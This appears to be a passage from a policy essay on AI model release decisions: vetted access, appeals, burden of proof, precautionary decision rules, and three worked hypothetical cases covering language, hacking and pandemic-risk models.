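Published criteria let outsiders see why they were excluded, but the criteria may favour established firms. A testing company that wants Red Team Access can qualify with a recognised accreditation, full membership of an established security body or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small company with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates and show evidence of recent work. A talented pair who started a company in Nairobi last spring and have no public credits yet would fail. Anthropic could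 let such applicants take a supervised practical test instead. It could also publish how many applicants it accepts by country and size, so that outsiders could spot a bias that individual refusals wouldn't reveal.

Critics also complain that the gatekeeper may favour its customers or allies. Anthropic's programme is open only to paying customers, and the company and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. A foreign electricity company may therefore need US government approval to test its power grid as thoroughly as an American competitor can.

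Independent selection would help with this. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over work like Project Glasswing. Such a body could rank applicants by how many people an attack on them would harm, and require the developer to give reasons for rejecting anyone on the list. It would need members from countries without a frontier developer, and funding that doesn't come from the applicants. It still could not overrule a government that banned exports of the model. In June 2026, such an order cut off even approved users of Mythos 5 overnight. *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported frustration across the security industry.

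Developers can also withdraw access from their critics. Under its rules, Anthropic may narrow or end access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but the rules don't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. A researcher who depends on the model may hesitate to publish an unflattering result even if Anthropic would never punish her.

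A right to appeal to an outside panel would reduce that fear if the developer had to give its reasons in writing and the panel could restore access. The developer would still need the power to suspend an account immediately if it suspected an attack, with a hearing within days. Auditors' contracts should also guarantee access for a fixed period and bar the developer from ending it because of any finding, however embarrassing.

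Vetted users also give up some privacy. Individual applicants must show government ID, and by default Anthropic keeps records of participants' activity so it can look for misuse. Those records could include unfixed flaws that a hospital has found in its own network, which would be very valuable to a thief. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the records on systems they control. Storing records this way protects the hospital better, but a dishonest user could try to tamper with them, so an independent party would need to be able to check that the records are complete.

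## Which questions should guide a release decision?

People who argue over whether a model should be open or closed are treating several separate decisions as one. Seven narrower questions are more useful:

1. Open in what respect?
2. To whom?
3. What could those people do that they cannot do already?
4. Which losses could nobody undo?
5. Who can audit the model, and may they publish what they find?
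6. Who can cut off access, and under what rules?
7. Who decides, and who can contest the decision?

A developer has to decide what it would release, and to whom, before anyone can estimate the danger. Questions about audits, cut-offs and appeals come last because a more dangerous model needs stricter rules for all three.

### What would the developer release, and to whom?

A developer should list what it would publish and the purpose of each part. For example, it can let auditors test a model for bias without publishing the weights, so bias testing alone doesn't justify publishing them. The list also makes gaps easy to see, such as weights published without any test results.

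A developer that publishes a model's weights gives them to everybody, but it still has to describe the people it is worried about. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared how twelve AI companies describe possible attackers in their safety policies. For hacking, Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing power. Other companies wrote "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" without defining the terms, and some described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing of this kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

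Zhang wants developers to specify each attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing. These details can change the result. If a model succeeds at a task once in 50 attempts, a student who can make five attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while a gang that can make 100 has about an 87% chance.

### What would the release add?

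A developer has to estimate marginal risk separately for each task. Commey points out that one model may adequately replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network or installing fixes. A developer that claims an equivalent model is already public should therefore state which tasks it compared. Commey also recommends counting the people who could act only because the model was public.

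Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company looked for this evidence before publishing its model Inkling. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It found no substantial increase in danger over existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use, which test scores alone might not reveal. But comparing Inkling with models that were already public leaves out the risk that accumulates across releases.

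Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models did biosecurity tasks about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. The tasks tested knowledge, so the trial doesn't show that anyone could have made a pathogen.

### Which losses could nobody undo?

A developer can't take back published weights, but keeping a model closed can also do permanent damage. Commey's baseline figures include a one-time loss for publishing weights and none for controlled access. Commey acknowledges that this is a simplification because thieves could compromise a closed provider, a political group could capture it, or many services that depend on it could fail at once.

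Developers can find such losses by planning for having made the wrong decision. Suppose someone discovers, a month after release, that a model can disable a common type of hospital equipment. The developer could switch off a hosted model, but could only warn hospitals if the model were open-weight. Now suppose the developer keeps the model private and a government uses it to end free elections. Nobody may have the power to restore them. Developers should write a plan for each kind of mistake and rehearse it with the people who would carry it out.

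### Who can check, cut off and object?

A developer that keeps its model closed should publish its contract with its auditors, so that outsiders can see how much access the auditors have and how freely they can publish.

Customers of a hosted service need to know when the provider may cut them off, how they can appeal and how quickly they could move to another model. The best evidence is a set of published rules and a record of past suspensions with the reasons for them.

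A developer that withholds a model can still be persuaded to release it later, but an objection to publication has to succeed before the weights are out. A developer that plans to publish a potentially dangerous model should therefore announce its reasons early enough for others to challenge them.

### Two frameworks for release

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, tells developers to judge four things together: where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, what the model can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when it poses more danger than society can absorb. Developers then sort models into green, yellow and red zones.

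The framework is strong on who might misuse a model. It describes four kinds of user, from ordinary people using published tricks to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. It also accounts for skilled users helping the others by sharing altered copies. Developers should therefore judge a model by the most a well-resourced group could get it to do.

The framework doesn't specify which society's resilience should set the threshold. The same model can exceed the threshold for one society but not for another, and an open release reaches both. A country with good hospitals and a large cybersecurity industry might absorb a release that would overwhelm a poorer neighbour.

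The framework also ties the amount of testing to the gap between a model and the best closed models, so a model far behind them needs only light testing. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model could be dangerous and still be far enough behind to qualify for light testing. The framework's red lines would still apply, but light testing is less likely to reveal that a model has crossed one.

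Özcan and colleagues take a simpler approach in their report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation (July 2025; preprint February 2026). They want a model to be more open the safer it has been shown to be. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download the weights under rules like those of UK Biobank, which controls access to health data. Others could use the model in a closed test environment without getting the weights. If a developer can't release a model safely, it "must not be released at all".

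The report calls this a tiered system but doesn't number the tiers, and it leaves the thresholds largely to government AI safety institutes and other experts. It also doesn't specify how the rule applies to a model when an equivalent is already public. Read literally, the rule would keep such a model closed even if doing so protected nobody.

Neither framework treats concentrated power as a danger to weigh against misuse. Concordia and Z.ai list the spread of power among the benefits of openness, but none of their four dimensions gets worse when a few organisations keep a model to themselves. They leave out systemic risks and loss of control over AI because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than closed release does. That is a reasonable limit for a framework about open weights, but a developer can follow it, suspend the release of a red model, and never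 have to say what it or its government will do with the copy it keeps. Özcan and colleagues admit that their approach might leave most of the world without the strongest models and suggest that this may be the safest course, but they don't consider what the countries and companies that still had those models might do to everyone else.

Z.ai also has an interest in where the framework's zone boundaries are set, because it publishes open-weight models. CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model available when it came out in June. Classifying such models as unacceptable would threaten the company's whole approach. This doesn't make the framework's advice wrong, and parts of it are stricter than Z.ai needed, but someone other than Z.ai should decide which zone its models belong in.

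### Who should have to prove their case?

An AI Frontiers article argues that those who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof. It says governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It wants regulators to consider how likely and how serious the harm is, how confident they are in that estimate, and what other defences exist, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Unlike the two frameworks, the article treats dependence on a few companies as a serious downside of caution.

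*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set by a regulator. The evidence would cover the model's outputs, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security and readiness for emergencies.

Each rule has a serious problem if applied to every model. Strong evidence of harm may come too late to stop an open-weight release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) adds that demands for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. It recommends that governments start by requiring companies and researchers to look for evidence of risk. But no developer can prove that a model is safe in every respect. According to Zhang, Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety.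 Developers can only be expected to prove narrower claims, such as that a model doesn't help novices much more than a search engine does.

The burden of proof can decide whether a developer may publish a model, even when everyone accepts the same test results. Suppose a new hacking model completes a simulated network attack in five of ten attempts, and the best public model completes it in three. With so few attempts, the new model's true success rate could plausibly be anything from 20 percentage points lower than the public model's to about 50 points higher. These results are too uncertain to prove either that the new model is more dangerous or that it is not much more dangerous. The developer may therefore publish if critics have to prove the first claim, but must wait if it has to prove the second.

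In this case the developer can run more tests. With 100 attempts for each model, the margin of error would shrink to about 13 points either way. The 200 attempts would cost about $9,200, at the AI Security Institute's figure of roughly $46 an attempt for GLM-5.2. The developer should pay for them, since it has the model and wants to publish it.

### Should the burden depend on what could go wrong?

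The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known statements from environmental law on what to do before the evidence is complete. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

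Some philosophers interpret precaution as maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which doesn't require any probabilities. But suppose publishing a translation model would bring a benefit of 10 units if all goes well and a loss of 1 if fraudsters use it, while withholding it would bring nothing. A developer following maximin would withhold the model to avoid the loss of 1, even though publishing it could bring a benefit of 10.

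Another rule, minimax regret, measures how far each outcome falls short of the best the developer could have achieved in the same circumstances, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall, or regret. For the translation model, the maximum regret is 1 from publishing and 10 from withholding, so the developer should publish. If misuse of another model would do 1,000 units of harm, the maximum regret from publishing is 1,000 and from withholding is still 10, so the developer should withhold. The rule gives sensible answers in both cases without probabilities, though someone still has to estimate the losses.

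The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, only when the probabilities are unknown or very uncertain, the threat is realistic, the rejected option has unacceptable outcomes, and the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Releasing a translation model does not meet these conditions because the worst outcome is tolerable. Releasing a model that could help start a pandemic may meet them, but only if keeping it closed guarantees something acceptable. If the company or government that keeps the model might use it to seize permanent power, neither option is safe, and maximin no longer clearly favours secrecy.

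A release decision should consider whether a loss can be reversed as well as how large it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should give up some benefit to keep the option of preventing it later. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 80. Six months of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 9. Releasing the model immediately has an expected value of 1, while testing it first and releasing it only if it is beneficial has an expected value of 8.1.

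| What the developer does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 | 1.0 |
| Tests for six months, then publishes only if the model is safe | 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
| Offers a hosted service now and can withdraw it after a loss of 4 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 | 8.6 |
| Waits six months, learns nothing and publishes anyway | 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 80 | 0.1 |

Testing a model before releasing its weights is far better than releasing them immediately, because the developer can't undo the release. If the developer could withdraw the model quickly, immediate release would be slightly better. Waiting without learning anything is the worst option, so people who ask for a delay should say what they expect to learn and by when.

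The burden of proof should shift towards the developer as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse. If a model could do only small or reparable harm, critics should have to show why it must stay closed, but if it could cause mass deaths, the developer should have to show an independent body that publishing it would add very little to the danger.

People will disagree about how large the possible loss is, so it should take less evidence of a threat to shift the burden than to justify a permanent refusal. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that a threat should count as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a close analogy. A trial in which a model helped novices with laboratory work would meet this standard, unlike a bare assertion that AI is dangerous.

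A developer that withholds a model because it says the model is too dangerous to publish has admitted that it holds something dangerous. It should therefore also have to show who can use the model internally, who checks those users and who could stop them.

Thinking Machines proposes that developers choose "the most open option the evidence supports". This is a good rule when the evidence is clear, but when it is mixed, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. The company acknowledges that it has not yet worked out how uncertainty should affect the decision or what evidence would justify moving from one stage of openness to the next.

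### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose a Bolivian university has trained a small model for speakers of Aymara, an indigenous language that commercial models handle badly. A company has built the hacking model described above. A third developer has a model that would give a novice substantial help in making a pandemic virus, and nothing comparable is public. The table gives reasonable answers for each.

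| Question | Aymara model | Hacking model | Pandemic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open in what respect? | Weights, code and a description of the data | Hosted use for a few weeks, then weights | Hosted use and test results, without dangerous details |
| To whom? | Everyone | Selected defenders, then everyone | Vetted laboratories |
| What could they do that they can't already? | Write good Aymara, including scam messages | Very little, if the public model is as capable | Make a pandemic virus with much less skill |
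| Which losses could nobody undo? | Exposure of private recordings | Harm from any attack the public model could not have carried out | Deaths in a pandemic, or misuse by whoever keeps the model |
| Who can audit it and publish? | Anyone | Outside testers before release, anyone afterwards | A permanent outside team, which may withhold only dangerous details |
| Who can cut off access? | Nobody | The company, until the weights are out | The developer at once, with an outside review within days |
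| Who decides, and who can object? | The university, after consulting speakers | The company, after publishing its reasons and hearing objections | A public authority, whose decision either side can appeal |

The university should publish the Aymara model because it adds almost no dangerous ability and would give speakers a tool that no company has given them. Fraudsters could use it to write more convincing messages in Aymara, but they already cheat people in Spanish. The university should compare the model with existing ones and check whether it repeats private text from its training data. A full study of what attackers could do by retraining it would be excessive. Casper and colleagues note that such tests are expensive because they involve fine-tuning, and that there are far too many open models to test them all this way with current methods.

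The decision would change if the university had trained the model on recordings from a clinic and users could get it to repeat what patients said. The university should then remove the recordings and retrain the model before publishing it, because nobody could make that information private again after release. It should also reconsider if the speakers had agreed only to the use of their recordings in schools, even if the model were perfectly safe.

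**The hacking model.** Suppose the company pays for the extra tests, and the new model succeeds in 34 of 100 attempts while the public one succeeds in 31. The early lead was mostly luck. The two models also perform similarly at finding flaws and writing attack code. The deciding factor is that the release would add little to what attackers can already do, since keeping the new model closed would not protect a hospital from the public one. The company can publish the weights after a short hosted period in which it reports the flaws it has found to the people who can fix them.

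The three approaches to release differ most here. AI Frontiers would probably allow publication, since nobody has confident evidence of additional harm. Concordia and Z.ai would take the similar public model into account but might still call for a staged release. Özcan and colleagues' rule could keep the model closed if nobody had shown that it was safe in itself.

A difference in hardware could reverse the decision. If the public model needs a rack of data-centre chips and the new one runs on a gaming computer, many more people could carry out an attack with the new one, even if the two models score the same. The company should also wait if a rival has promised an equivalent model but not yet released it.

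Suppose that, in a trial, novices using a version of a model without refusals complete six of ten stages of harmless laboratory work similar to making a virus, while novices with a search engine complete two. The developer should not publish the weights, because the model both gives novices a large new ability and could contribute to a pandemic, whose deaths nobody could reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, such as one with expert-level knowledge of viruses. AI Frontiers' own test might also support withholding the weights, since the trial provides specific evidence of danger. Its remaining objection would be that DNA companies could screen for suspicious orders instead, but an attacker needs to find only one supplier that doesn't.

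The decision could change if the developer trained a version without the dangerous knowledge and independent experts could not restore that knowledge, even with plenty of money and suitable data. The developer could then publish that version and keep the original for vetted laboratories. The decision could also change if new trials showed that the model helped novices no more than a search engine does. If an equivalent model became public, withholding this one would protect few people, and the developer could publish it if doing so would help those working on vaccines and detection.

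The weights should stay private even if the developer might use the model to threaten a country, because the developer would keep its copy after publishing them and everyone else would gain the same ability. It would be better to require an independent body to approve each sensitive use, or to make the developer delete the dangerous version.
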